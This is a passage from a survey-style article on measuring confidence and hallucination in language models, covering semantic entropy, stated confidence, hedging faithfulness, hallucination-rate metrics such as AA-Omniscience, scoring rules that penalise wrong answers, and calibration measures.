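Researchers have also tried to improve the grouping step, which requires a yes-or-no decision on whether answers such as "1998" and "1 October 1998" mean the same thing. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) describe several successors in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*. One uses degrees of similarity between answers, another compares answers in pairs without grouping them, and a third weights differences in meaning by the answers' probabilities. Their own version adjusts for how unstable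 the token probabilities are. They report that it beat earlier methods across 116 experiments, all on models with at most 13 billion parameters.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions other variants designed to use less computation, including semantic entropy probes, which aim to provide a similar signal, and simple probes for long texts, which avoid repeated sampling. Like the truthfulness probes discussed earlier, they depend on a signal in the activations that may change with the task.

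### The same wrong answer every time

If the model gives the same wrong answer, 1908, all ten times, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar acknowledged this limitation in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) and added that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is "confident and systematic".

Such errors are not rare. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 3 8B gave ten answers each to questions from SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia passages. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain. That could help when the model has some uncertainty that sampling doesn't reveal, but it is less clear how it would help with a falsehood the model has learned thoroughly.

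Larger models may not solve the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), these repeated errors stayed as frequent or became more frequent as models grew. All four kinds of detector tested, including some that do not rely on agreement, had clear difficulty catching them. Detection improved with a probe that also used a second model. This makes sense if the two models have learned different mistakes, although models with similar training data may share many of them.

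Consistency can also fail over a longer period. For ten weeks, a team from the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) reports the first results, based on answers to 22 questions that the team annotated by hand. Answers to many of the questions were reliable, but there were clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

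A person who asks a chatbot a question once cannot know whether it would give a different answer the next day. But a change from one day to the next is harder to interpret than differences among ten answers sampled together. The developer may have updated the chatbot, or a web search may have returned different pages. The facts may also have changed, in which case the user needs a different answer.

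Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current and applying rules from one part of the UK to the whole country. If a chatbot gave last year's figure every day for ten weeks, neither semantic entropy nor a daily comparison would reveal the error, because the answers would be consistent.

### Asking for a number

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, without access to its probabilities and without repeating the question, but the confidence it states is nearly always high. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) analysed stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 33 models that each answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions. The median model gave 90 or more on 91% of the questions, and Gemma 3 1B gave exactly 100 on 96% of them.

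A model's stated confidence can still be useful for comparing its answers. On average, a model had about a 70% chance of giving a right answer a higher number than a wrong one, with a range from 50% to 81%. So an answer that a model rates 99 may be more likely to be right than one it rates 92, even if neither number is accurate as a percentage. But if a developer set a chatbot to abstain whenever its stated confidence fell below 50, most models would almost never abstain.

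Measured confidence also depends on whether the answer appears to be the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question and an answer, placing the answer either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's message. They then asked for the model's confidence using P(True), a percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many points higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

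| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with options, six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without options, the same models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The effect is somewhat smaller without options, but it clearly still occurs. It also varies with how the model is asked about its confidence. For Qwen3-30B without options, P(True) rose by less than a point, which was not statistically significant, while confidence on the verbal scale rose by 28 points.

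On the multiple-choice test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models each of the four options in turn, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen. The rise in confidence therefore came from the framing and not from any earlier reasoning that supported the answer. The four confidence figures for one question should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, depending on how the question was asked, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

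The researchers suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but three of the four options are always wrong, so almost any change that lowers confidence would narrow it. The researchers generally found no clear separation between the confidence figures for right and wrong answers. The method is therefore a simple way to correct inflated confidence figures, but there is less evidence that it helps identify errors.

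### Judging the wording

Most users never ask for a number, and judge a model's confidence from the answer itself. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured whether the wording matches the model's internal confidence. They defined the decisiveness of a claim as the probability that a reader would give it, judging only from the answer. A judge model, Gemini Ultra, estimated this. For internal confidence, they sampled 20 more answers to the question and computed

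confidence = 1 − (share of the repeated answers that contradict the claim)

They called the match between the two faithfulness:

faithfulness = 1 − (average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims)

Suppose a model writes "The library opened in 1908. I think Edith Marsh designed it." The first claim has a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 0.6. The second has a decisiveness of 0.6, because of the hedge, and a confidence of 0.9, because nearly all the repeated answers name Marsh. The differences are 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.35, so the faithfulness is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The missing hedge and the unnecessary one both lower the score.

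Yona and colleagues checked both parts of the measure. The judge's ratings of phrases such as "highly likely" generally agreed with a survey of how people understand them. On 100 examples, its confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' labels.

They then tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed. Faithfulness was between 0.52 and 0.57. A model that never hedges should score about 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its confidence and the researchers gave every level of confidence equal weight.

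Telling the models to hedge when they were uncertain helped only a little. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, and most were below 0.60. The models did add hedges, but often to answers they gave consistently, and they stated some inconsistent answers without hedging.

These models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current chatbots. Under this definition, a wrong answer can also get a perfect faithfulness score, even from a newer model. If a model wrongly answers 1908 in all 20 repetitions and writes it without a hedge, its faithfulness is 1 because the wording matches the model's internal confidence.

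### One confidence for each claim

Yona and colleagues defined faithfulness for answers with any number of claims, but tested it on short answers containing one claim each. A long answer usually mixes claims the model would repeat every time with claims it would not, so a single confidence score for the whole answer would not show which claims are which.

*MetaFaith* (2025) applies the same comparison to each claim separately. A judge model splits the answer into assertions and rates the decisiveness of each from 0 to 1. It then compares each assertion with other answers that the model gave to the same prompt. When answers are long, many of these other answers will not mention a given assertion, so the method needs a rule for such cases. *MetaFaith* scores an answer as 0 if it is consistent with the assertion, 1 if it contradicts it, and 0.5 if neither can be determined.

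That choice can affect the result more than any other part of the calculation. Suppose a model writes that the mayor opened the library before a crowd of 400. Of 20 other answers, 2 agree with the claim, 2 contradict it, and 16 do not mention the opening.

| Rule | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Silence counts as agreement | 0.90 |
| Silence counts as half | 0.50 |
| Silence counts as disagreement | 0.10 |

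Yona and colleagues' formula would give the first rule if applied unchanged to long answers. The third rule penalizes true but minor details that a model might not repeat.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) samples 25 answers, records whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and computes the entropy over these three groups. This adapts semantic entropy to single claims, but a low value doesn't show which group most answers fall into. If 1 answer supports the claim about the mayor and 24 do not mention it, the entropy is only 0.17, out of a maximum of 1.10. If all 25 contradict it, the entropy is zero. The model doesn't consistently support the claim in either case, so a researcher should report which group is largest alongside the entropy.

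Farquhar and colleagues asked about each claim directly, which avoided most cases where a new sample doesn't mention the claim. For the biographies that GPT-4 wrote, they had a language model turn every claim into questions to which the claim might be the answer, such as "Who designed the library?" GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. They computed the entropy over those three answers and the original claim, and averaged it over the questions. If the original claim and two of the new answers name Marsh and the third new answer names somebody else, the groups are 3 and 1 and the entropy is 0.56.

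On these biographies, the method separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only when the researchers had set aside the most doubtful fifth of the claims. But a question written from a claim can repeat the claim's error. For example, "Who opened the library?" presupposes an opening ceremony, so a model might name the mayor every time and appear certain even if there was no ceremony.

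### Changes that have nothing to do with the answer

A confidence score that worked on one version of a model may not work after more training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 scores on six models before and after fine-tuning for translation, question answering or maths. The scores used token probabilities, agreement or both. The paper measured how well each score ranked good outputs above bad ones. After fine-tuning, the ranking got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the combinations that got worse and 47 of those that got better.

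Although the split was even, a developer has to use one score on one model, and could not have predicted from the original model which way that score would go. Fine-tuning tended to make probability-based scores overconfident and agreement-based scores underconfident. In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70. Part of the reason is that a score can rise simply because an output resembles the new training data.

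The phrases a model uses while reasoning may also shift its confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) had seven models reason about multiple-choice questions, then measured the probability each model gave to the option it chose. They used regression to find which phrases of up to five words went with higher or lower confidence. Some phrases that sound doubtful, with words such as "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps", went with higher confidence. Many of the phrases that went with lower confidence came from algebra, such as "denote". One of the five question sets was about maths, so the algebra phrases may just have marked harder questions.

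Ozaki and colleagues tested whether certain phrases cause overconfidence by telling the models to avoid the five most associated with high confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in six of the seven models. In Phi-4 mini, it fell from 28.5 points to 12.8. But when they told the models to use those phrases, the gap also narrowed in five of the seven, and in Phi-4 mini it fell to 13.2. If the phrases caused overconfidence, telling the models to use them should have widened the gap.

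The instructions also changed the models' accuracy. Encouraging the phrases lowered Phi-4 mini's from 66% to 25%, and discouraging them raised Qwen 2.5's from 27% to 50%. The experiment therefore shows that superficial changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's confidence, but it is weak evidence that these particular phrases cause the change.

### Checking that the signal works at all

All these measures produce a number even when it is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Cacioli borrowed a precaution from personality tests, in which psychologists first check whether somebody has ticked "true" for everything. For a model, this means checking whether its confidence varies with correctness before interpreting that confidence further.

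The main data come from 20 models, which answered 452 questions with two options each. After every answer, the model had to keep it or withdraw it. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked out from its published rates:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 411 | 23 |
| Withdrawn | 17 | 1 |

The screen uses two rates from this table: the share of wrong answers that the model kept and the share of right answers that it withdrew. Gemini kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers (96%) and withdrew 17 of its 428 right ones (4%). It withdrew right and wrong answers at about the same rate, so keeping an answer was no evidence that the answer was right. GLM-5 also kept nearly all its answers, but it withdrew 4 of its 20 wrong ones (20%) and only 3 of its 432 right ones (0.7%).

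A model's signal is "Valid" if it withdraws wrong answers significantly more often than right ones and neither rate is extreme. It is "Invalid" if the model clearly keeps almost all its wrong answers, withdraws most of its right answers, or withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones. Anything less certain is "Indeterminate". Fifteen models were Valid, four were Indeterminate, and one, DeepSeek-R1, was Invalid because it withdrew 95% of its right answers.

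A verdict of Valid is a modest standard, since GLM-5 met it while keeping 80% of its errors. The verdicts are also unstable. When Cacioli drew random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. Strong models are especially hard to judge because they make few errors. The screen needs at least 35 errors to show that a model keeps nearly all of them, and Gemini made only 24.

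When models state their confidence as a percentage, whether they are rated Valid or Invalid depends on the researcher's cutoff between high and low confidence. With a cutoff of 50, 24 of the 33 models were Invalid, because they stated confidence above 50 for nearly all their answers. With a cutoff between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 were Valid. The rating also depends on the prompt. In data that other researchers had collected from 11 older models, the share of Invalid results ranged from 19% to 60% across 17 ways of asking for confidence.

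A model could pass on one measure of confidence and fail on another. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked their answers fairly well when they gave percentages. Three Gemma 3 models were Valid when they kept or withdrew answers, but their percentages were close to useless. Across the 20 models, results on the two measures were practically uncorrelated. Researchers therefore have to check their chosen measure on the kind of question they plan to ask.

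These results come from the corrected version of the paper, dated November 2026. The first version mistakenly reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more confident when it was wrong, keeping its wrong answers and withdrawing its right ones. The testing software had recorded 71 refusals as answers that the model kept, and the grading program had marked them wrong. In another data set, the software had filled in a default of 50 for 980 of one model's 1,500 confidence figures.

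All 71 refusals were in the only free-text part of the test, which had 72 questions. A program graded those answers by matching strings, and it marked some correct answers wrong because of their notation, including a formula for water. When Cacioli allowed for differences in notation, 83 of the 168 errors the program had recorded across all the models were correct. The models had kept 80 of those answers, which would have counted as confident errors. A separate, stricter regrade found 73 correct answers. Cacioli left the free-text questions out of the main analysis, so the verdicts apply only to multiple-choice questions.

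## How to separate confident error from accuracy

Suppose we ask two models the same 100 factual questions. Model A gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 50. Both have an accuracy of 40%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank them equally, even though A gives six times as many wrong answers.

Four other calculations separate them:

| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
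|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, out of all questions | wrong / all | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong, out of answers given | wrong / (right + wrong) | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | wrong / (wrong + abstained) | 100% | 17% |
| Net score | right − wrong, per 100 questions | −20 | +30 |

A developer who wants to know how many false answers will reach users needs wrong answers as a share of all questions. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs wrong answers as a share of answers given. A third measure leaves out the questions the model got right and gives wrong answers as a share of the rest, which shows how often the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The net score subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones.

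Two of these figures are called "hallucination rate". OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives B 10%. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a leaderboard from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by questions not answered correctly, which gives B 17%.

None of the four measures support, and they treat a wrong answer as confident simply because the model gave it instead of abstaining.

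### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, so the test may favour related models. The tested models have no web search. The prompt asks for only the answer and states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

A judge model then sorts the answers into four groups: right, partly right, wrong, and no attempt. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The judge counts "25" as partly right, "28.0" as wrong, and "I'm not certain" as no attempt. Under its instructions, it also counts some hedged answers as no attempt, such as a statement of ignorance followed by two candidate answers. Most of the answers marked wrong are therefore stated without hedging, so they are a reasonable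 stand-in for confident errors.

The two main scores are

hallucination rate = wrong / (partly right + wrong + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

In the first results, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which works out to about 39 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Because their accuracy was equal, the gap reflects a real difference in how often they guessed wrongly.

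The hallucination rate is harder to interpret when models differ in accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%. It gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, or 1.4 for every right one, while Grok 4 gave one wrong answer for every right one. An answer from Haiku was therefore more likely to be wrong than one from Grok 4, even though Haiku's hallucination rate was less than half of Grok 4's.

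The latest scores come from a harder version with 3,000 questions, released in October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led on it that month, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon's 11% comes from *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu. The two GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

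| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

Fable's figure follows from its other two scores. It gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12 in 100 wrong (79 − 67). Those 12 are about 57% of the 21 that it doesn't get right. Rounding in the published scores could change this figure by several percentage points.

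A model can get a very low hallucination rate by hardly ever answering. Fable has the highest accuracy and net score on the leaderboard, yet its hallucination rate is seven times that of LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The difference in wrong answers is much smaller. LFM3-1.7B's rate of 8% means it gave at most 8 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with Fable's 12. Artificial Analysis reported that another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the older version of the test in September, at 1%.

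### How learning can raise the rate

The same calculation can give a model a worse hallucination rate after it learns more answers. Suppose further training teaches model B the answers to 40 of the 50 questions on which it used to abstain, and nothing else changes. It now gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate rises from 17% (10/60) to 50% (10/20), although it makes no new false claims. Its net score rises from 30 to 70.

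This happens because each model's denominator contains only the questions that model fails to answer correctly, which are few for a strong model and nearly the whole test for a weak one.

This effect could explain some of the rise from Argon's 4% to Carbon's 11%. But if both models gave the same number of wrong answers, Carbon would have to miss or decline only about a third as many questions as Argon. That would be a huge gain between two models released about two weeks apart, so Carbon probably gives more wrong answers than Argon.

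Reporting accuracy alongside the hallucination rate helps, but adding the two together can again penalize a model for answering more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With 80 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 10 abstentions, B would get 8 points for accuracy and 2.5 for its hallucination rate, or 10.5 in all. If B answered those last 10 questions correctly instead of abstaining, it would get 9 points for accuracy and none for its hallucination rate, because it would have answered every question it missed. Its total would fall to 9.

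The net score avoids this fault, but a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth among the first 36 models, with a score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that every real model attempted at least 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a whole point. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25, while one that never answered would still score zero.

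### Accuracy also depends on guessing

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show why accuracy is not a pure measure of knowledge. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it, first with the ordinary prompt and then with an instruction to make a best guess when unsure.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
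| GPT-5-mini, ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, the older o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, despite giving nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. The ordinary accuracy scores therefore partly measured willingness to guess. OpenAI had earlier published a similar comparison in which GPT-5-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, so the exact figures are not very stable.

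The two GPT-5-mini rows also give some idea of how well the model chose when to abstain. With the ordinary prompt, 43% of its answers were right. When told to guess, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions but only about 6 more right ones, a success rate of 9% for the additional answers. Some answers may have changed between the two runs, but a gap that large suggests the model mostly abstained where it would have been wrong.

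A developer who cared only about ordinary accuracy would still choose o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, uses a judge model to rate replies from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" might earn a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could earn a 5 or 6.

### Stating the penalty in the question

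Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which puts the scoring rule in the prompt. AA-Omniscience nearly does this. It tells the model that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how sure the model should be before answering.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns

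p − (1 − p) × L

on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than the threshold

t = L / (1 + L)

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points give confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error, where t is the threshold as a fraction. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because they thought its incentives were easier to understand.

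Models A and B show what the penalties do to a score. These are points per 100 questions:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | −20 | 30 |
| 3 | −140 | 10 |
| 9 | −500 | −50 |

At a penalty of 9, even B scores worse than a model that never answers, because only 80% of its answers are right and the threshold is 90%. This is hardly a fair test of B's judgement if the prompt didn't state the penalty. With an open rubric, B could abstain on more questions.

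### The experiment on four models

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple way of reducing errors. In this method, a model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers are consistent. The system gives the first answer if they are and abstains otherwise. The method is similar to semantic entropy but cruder.

They ran it on SimpleQA in February 2026. Each cell gives the average score per question without the consistency check, then with it.

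| Model | Penalty 0, not stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

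The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. The second column applies a penalty of 1, which subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, so the difference between the two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions and right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer looking only at accuracy would see the 7-point loss but miss the 30-point drop in wrong answers.

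Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour, even without any check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 responded most to the opposite instruction, to guess, which raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. Its ordinary score had therefore understated how much it could answer.

The gains in the third column are weaker evidence because they don't show the same method succeeding under a new scoring rule. Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the consistency check with a prompt that chose the better of two answers. When errors lost a point, the check raised the score whether or not the prompt stated the penalty. Much of the benefit to developers would therefore come from penalising errors, rather than from stating the penalty in the prompt.

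At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. A negative score means that the share of the model's answers that were right was below the threshold, which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Each model would have scored higher by never answering. Nearly all the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid a negative score.

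Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, but it could also mean that the model's confidence was reasonable and the model applied the rule badly. Separating the two explanations would require recording the model's confidence in each answer and checking whether it answered when that confidence was below the threshold.

### Objections to open rubrics

People using chatbots rarely state a penalty for errors. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions scoring but still guess in ordinary conversation, and a test that states its scoring rule would miss this. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. They add that such tests could measure whether a model infers how serious a mistake would be without being told. For example, an invented meaning for an abbreviation usually does less harm than an invented load limit for a lift.

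Their three outcomes also don't include a category for hedged answers. If a model writes "I would guess 1908", a grader has to count it as an answer or an abstention, and either choice loses information. The scoring rule does not measure whether an answer is supported, so a lucky guess earns full marks.

### Measures that use the model's confidence

All the scores so far reduce confidence to a choice between answering and abstaining. If a model gives a confidence figure with each answer, four common measures can use it.

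**Expected calibration error** compares confidence with results. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

**The Brier score** is the average squared gap between the confidence in each answer and its result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong:

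Brier = (1/N) × Σ (confidence_i − result_i)²

**AUROC** measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores for probes and semantic entropy in earlier sections are AUROCs.

**A risk-coverage curve** shows what would happen if the model gave only its most confident answers:

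risk at coverage c = share of wrong answers among the most confident fraction c

Two hypothetical models show which of these still depend on accuracy. Each gives 100 answers. The weaker model gets 50 right and the stronger one gets 90 right. Both state either 90% or 50% confidence in each answer. They separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, since both state 90% confidence in 80% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones.

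| Measure | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 20% | 3% |
| Risk at 100% coverage | 50% | 10% |

The two models have the same AUROC, so their confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones equally well. The stronger model does better on every other metric only because it makes fewer errors.

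Calibration error can depend heavily on accuracy. If a model says 95% every time, its calibration error is the difference between 95% and its accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, reported calibration errors above 70% for most models in mid-2025, when Kalai and colleagues found no accuracy score above 30%. When accuracy is that low, a model that expresses high confidence will almost inevitably have a large calibration error.

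Low calibration error does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its Brier score would be 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%, but in both cases its confidence would not help a user find errors. Kalai and colleagues add that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while one that is always right but always states 0% has the worst possible calibration.

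A risk-coverage curve always ends at the model's overall error rate. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which therefore depends partly on the model's accuracy. They can remove some of this dependence by subtracting the smallest area possible at that accuracy.

AUROC has no such direct link to accuracy, but it still depends on the choice of questions. Answers are easier to rank when some questions are very easy and others very hard. A stronger model may also have only subtle errors left, which are harder to detect. None of these measures covers questions on which a model abstained, because there is no answer to grade, so comparing a model that abstains often with one that rarely does requires making both answer every question.

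### A typology from clinical psychology

*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) tries to describe what kind of errors models make as well as how many. It borrows from Kopelman's 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease. Kopelman distinguished spontaneous confabulation, which is confident, elaborate and coherent, from provoked confabulation, which consists of briefer wrong answers to direct questions.

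The paper turns three features of these errors into measurements:

- The entropy of the model's token probabilities stands for how confidently it delivers the answer.
- An elaboration ratio stands for how much narrative it builds around the answer.
- The gap between its self-reported and actual confidence stands for failed self-monitoring.

In one study, researchers classified 200 answers to TriviaQA questions from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning off, the model refused to answer 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and got 17% right, but the researchers classed 66% of its answers as confabulation (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked).

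With reasoning, the model answered far more questions and was slightly more reliable when it answered. Without reasoning, it neither refused nor correctly answered 28% of questions. If it answered all of these wrongly, reasoning raised wrong answers from 28% to 83% of all questions but lowered them from 90% to 83% of answers given. No single score could show both changes, and accuracy alone would suggest that reasoning simply helped.

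It is less clear how much the clinical categories add. Every TriviaQA question is a direct question, so the same kind of prompt produced both the "spontaneous" and the "provoked" errors, which differ in style. Reasoning also makes a model write more, which could raise the elaboration ratio by itself. The automatic labels agreed fairly well with human labels (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but that figure comes from only 50 examples, and all the answers came from one very small model.

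Kim and colleagues would classify some of these errors differently. They reserve "confabulation" for errors that persist in every run, so an error that disappeared when the reasoning mode was off would not count. They use "semantic illusion" for errors a model makes despite having the relevant information, and they expect these to be especially common in step-by-step reasoning, where a model may elaborate on a false premise.

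### Counting support and confidence together

A researcher can avoid many of these problems in prose answers by giving each claim two labels, one for support and one for expressed confidence. Suppose two chatbots each write 100 claims about a town library, and graders check them against the same archive file.

| | First chatbot: no hedge | First chatbot: hedged | Second chatbot: no hedge | Second chatbot: hedged |
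|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 70 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| Not supported | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Both chatbots have support for 75% of their claims, so their factual precision is the same. However, the first chatbot made 20 unsupported claims confidently, meaning without hedging, and the second made 5 (bottom row).

The top row is a necessary check because a chatbot that began every sentence with "perhaps" would make no confident unsupported claims, but its hedges would be useless. The second chatbot hedges 33% of its supported claims, compared with 7% for the first. Its hedges are still informative, because it hedges 80% of its unsupported claims.

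Where the facts are known, researchers can add accuracy as a third label. An unhedged, unsupported claim that Edith Marsh designed the library would stay in the same cell but be marked as true. Researchers can also fill in the table a second time using internal confidence. If internal confidence in an unhedged, unsupported claim is low, this suggests that the wording does not reflect the model's uncertainty. High internal confidence suggests an error that better wording alone would not fix.

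The number of abstentions and the number of claims per answer belong beside the table. Otherwise a chatbot could look better by writing less.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

The simplest fair comparison is between models with the same accuracy. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave answers that matched the entity's description 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of all questions and Gemma on 58.7%. Almost all of this difference came from abstention, since Llama abstained on about 31% of questions and Gemma on about 3%.

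The two OpenAI models on SimpleQA are a similar pair, because their accuracies were within two points of each other when both had to guess. Matching models on this forced accuracy is better than matching them on ordinary accuracy, which also depends on how willing each model is to guess.

When no such pair exists, researchers can keep the set of questions fixed. Before its extra training, model B failed to answer 60 questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 10 of them. Afterwards it still gave wrong answers to 10 of those 60, so its rate on the fixed set stays at 17% instead of rising to 50%. Researchers should choose the set using a separate run or other models. Some misses are due to chance, so choosing questions that one of the compared models missed would bias the comparison against that model.

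Question difficulty needs the same care. Suppose two models take a test with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Of the questions each model doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer to 20% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, and abstains on the rest.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions not answered correctly | 30, of which 6 wrong | 5, of which 1 wrong |
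| Hard questions not answered correctly | 50, of which 30 wrong | 45, of which 27 wrong |
| Overall hallucination rate | 45% | 56% |
| Average of the easy and hard rates | 40% | 40% |

The stronger model's overall rate is higher only because more of its failures are on hard questions. Giving each level of difficulty equal weight removes the difference.

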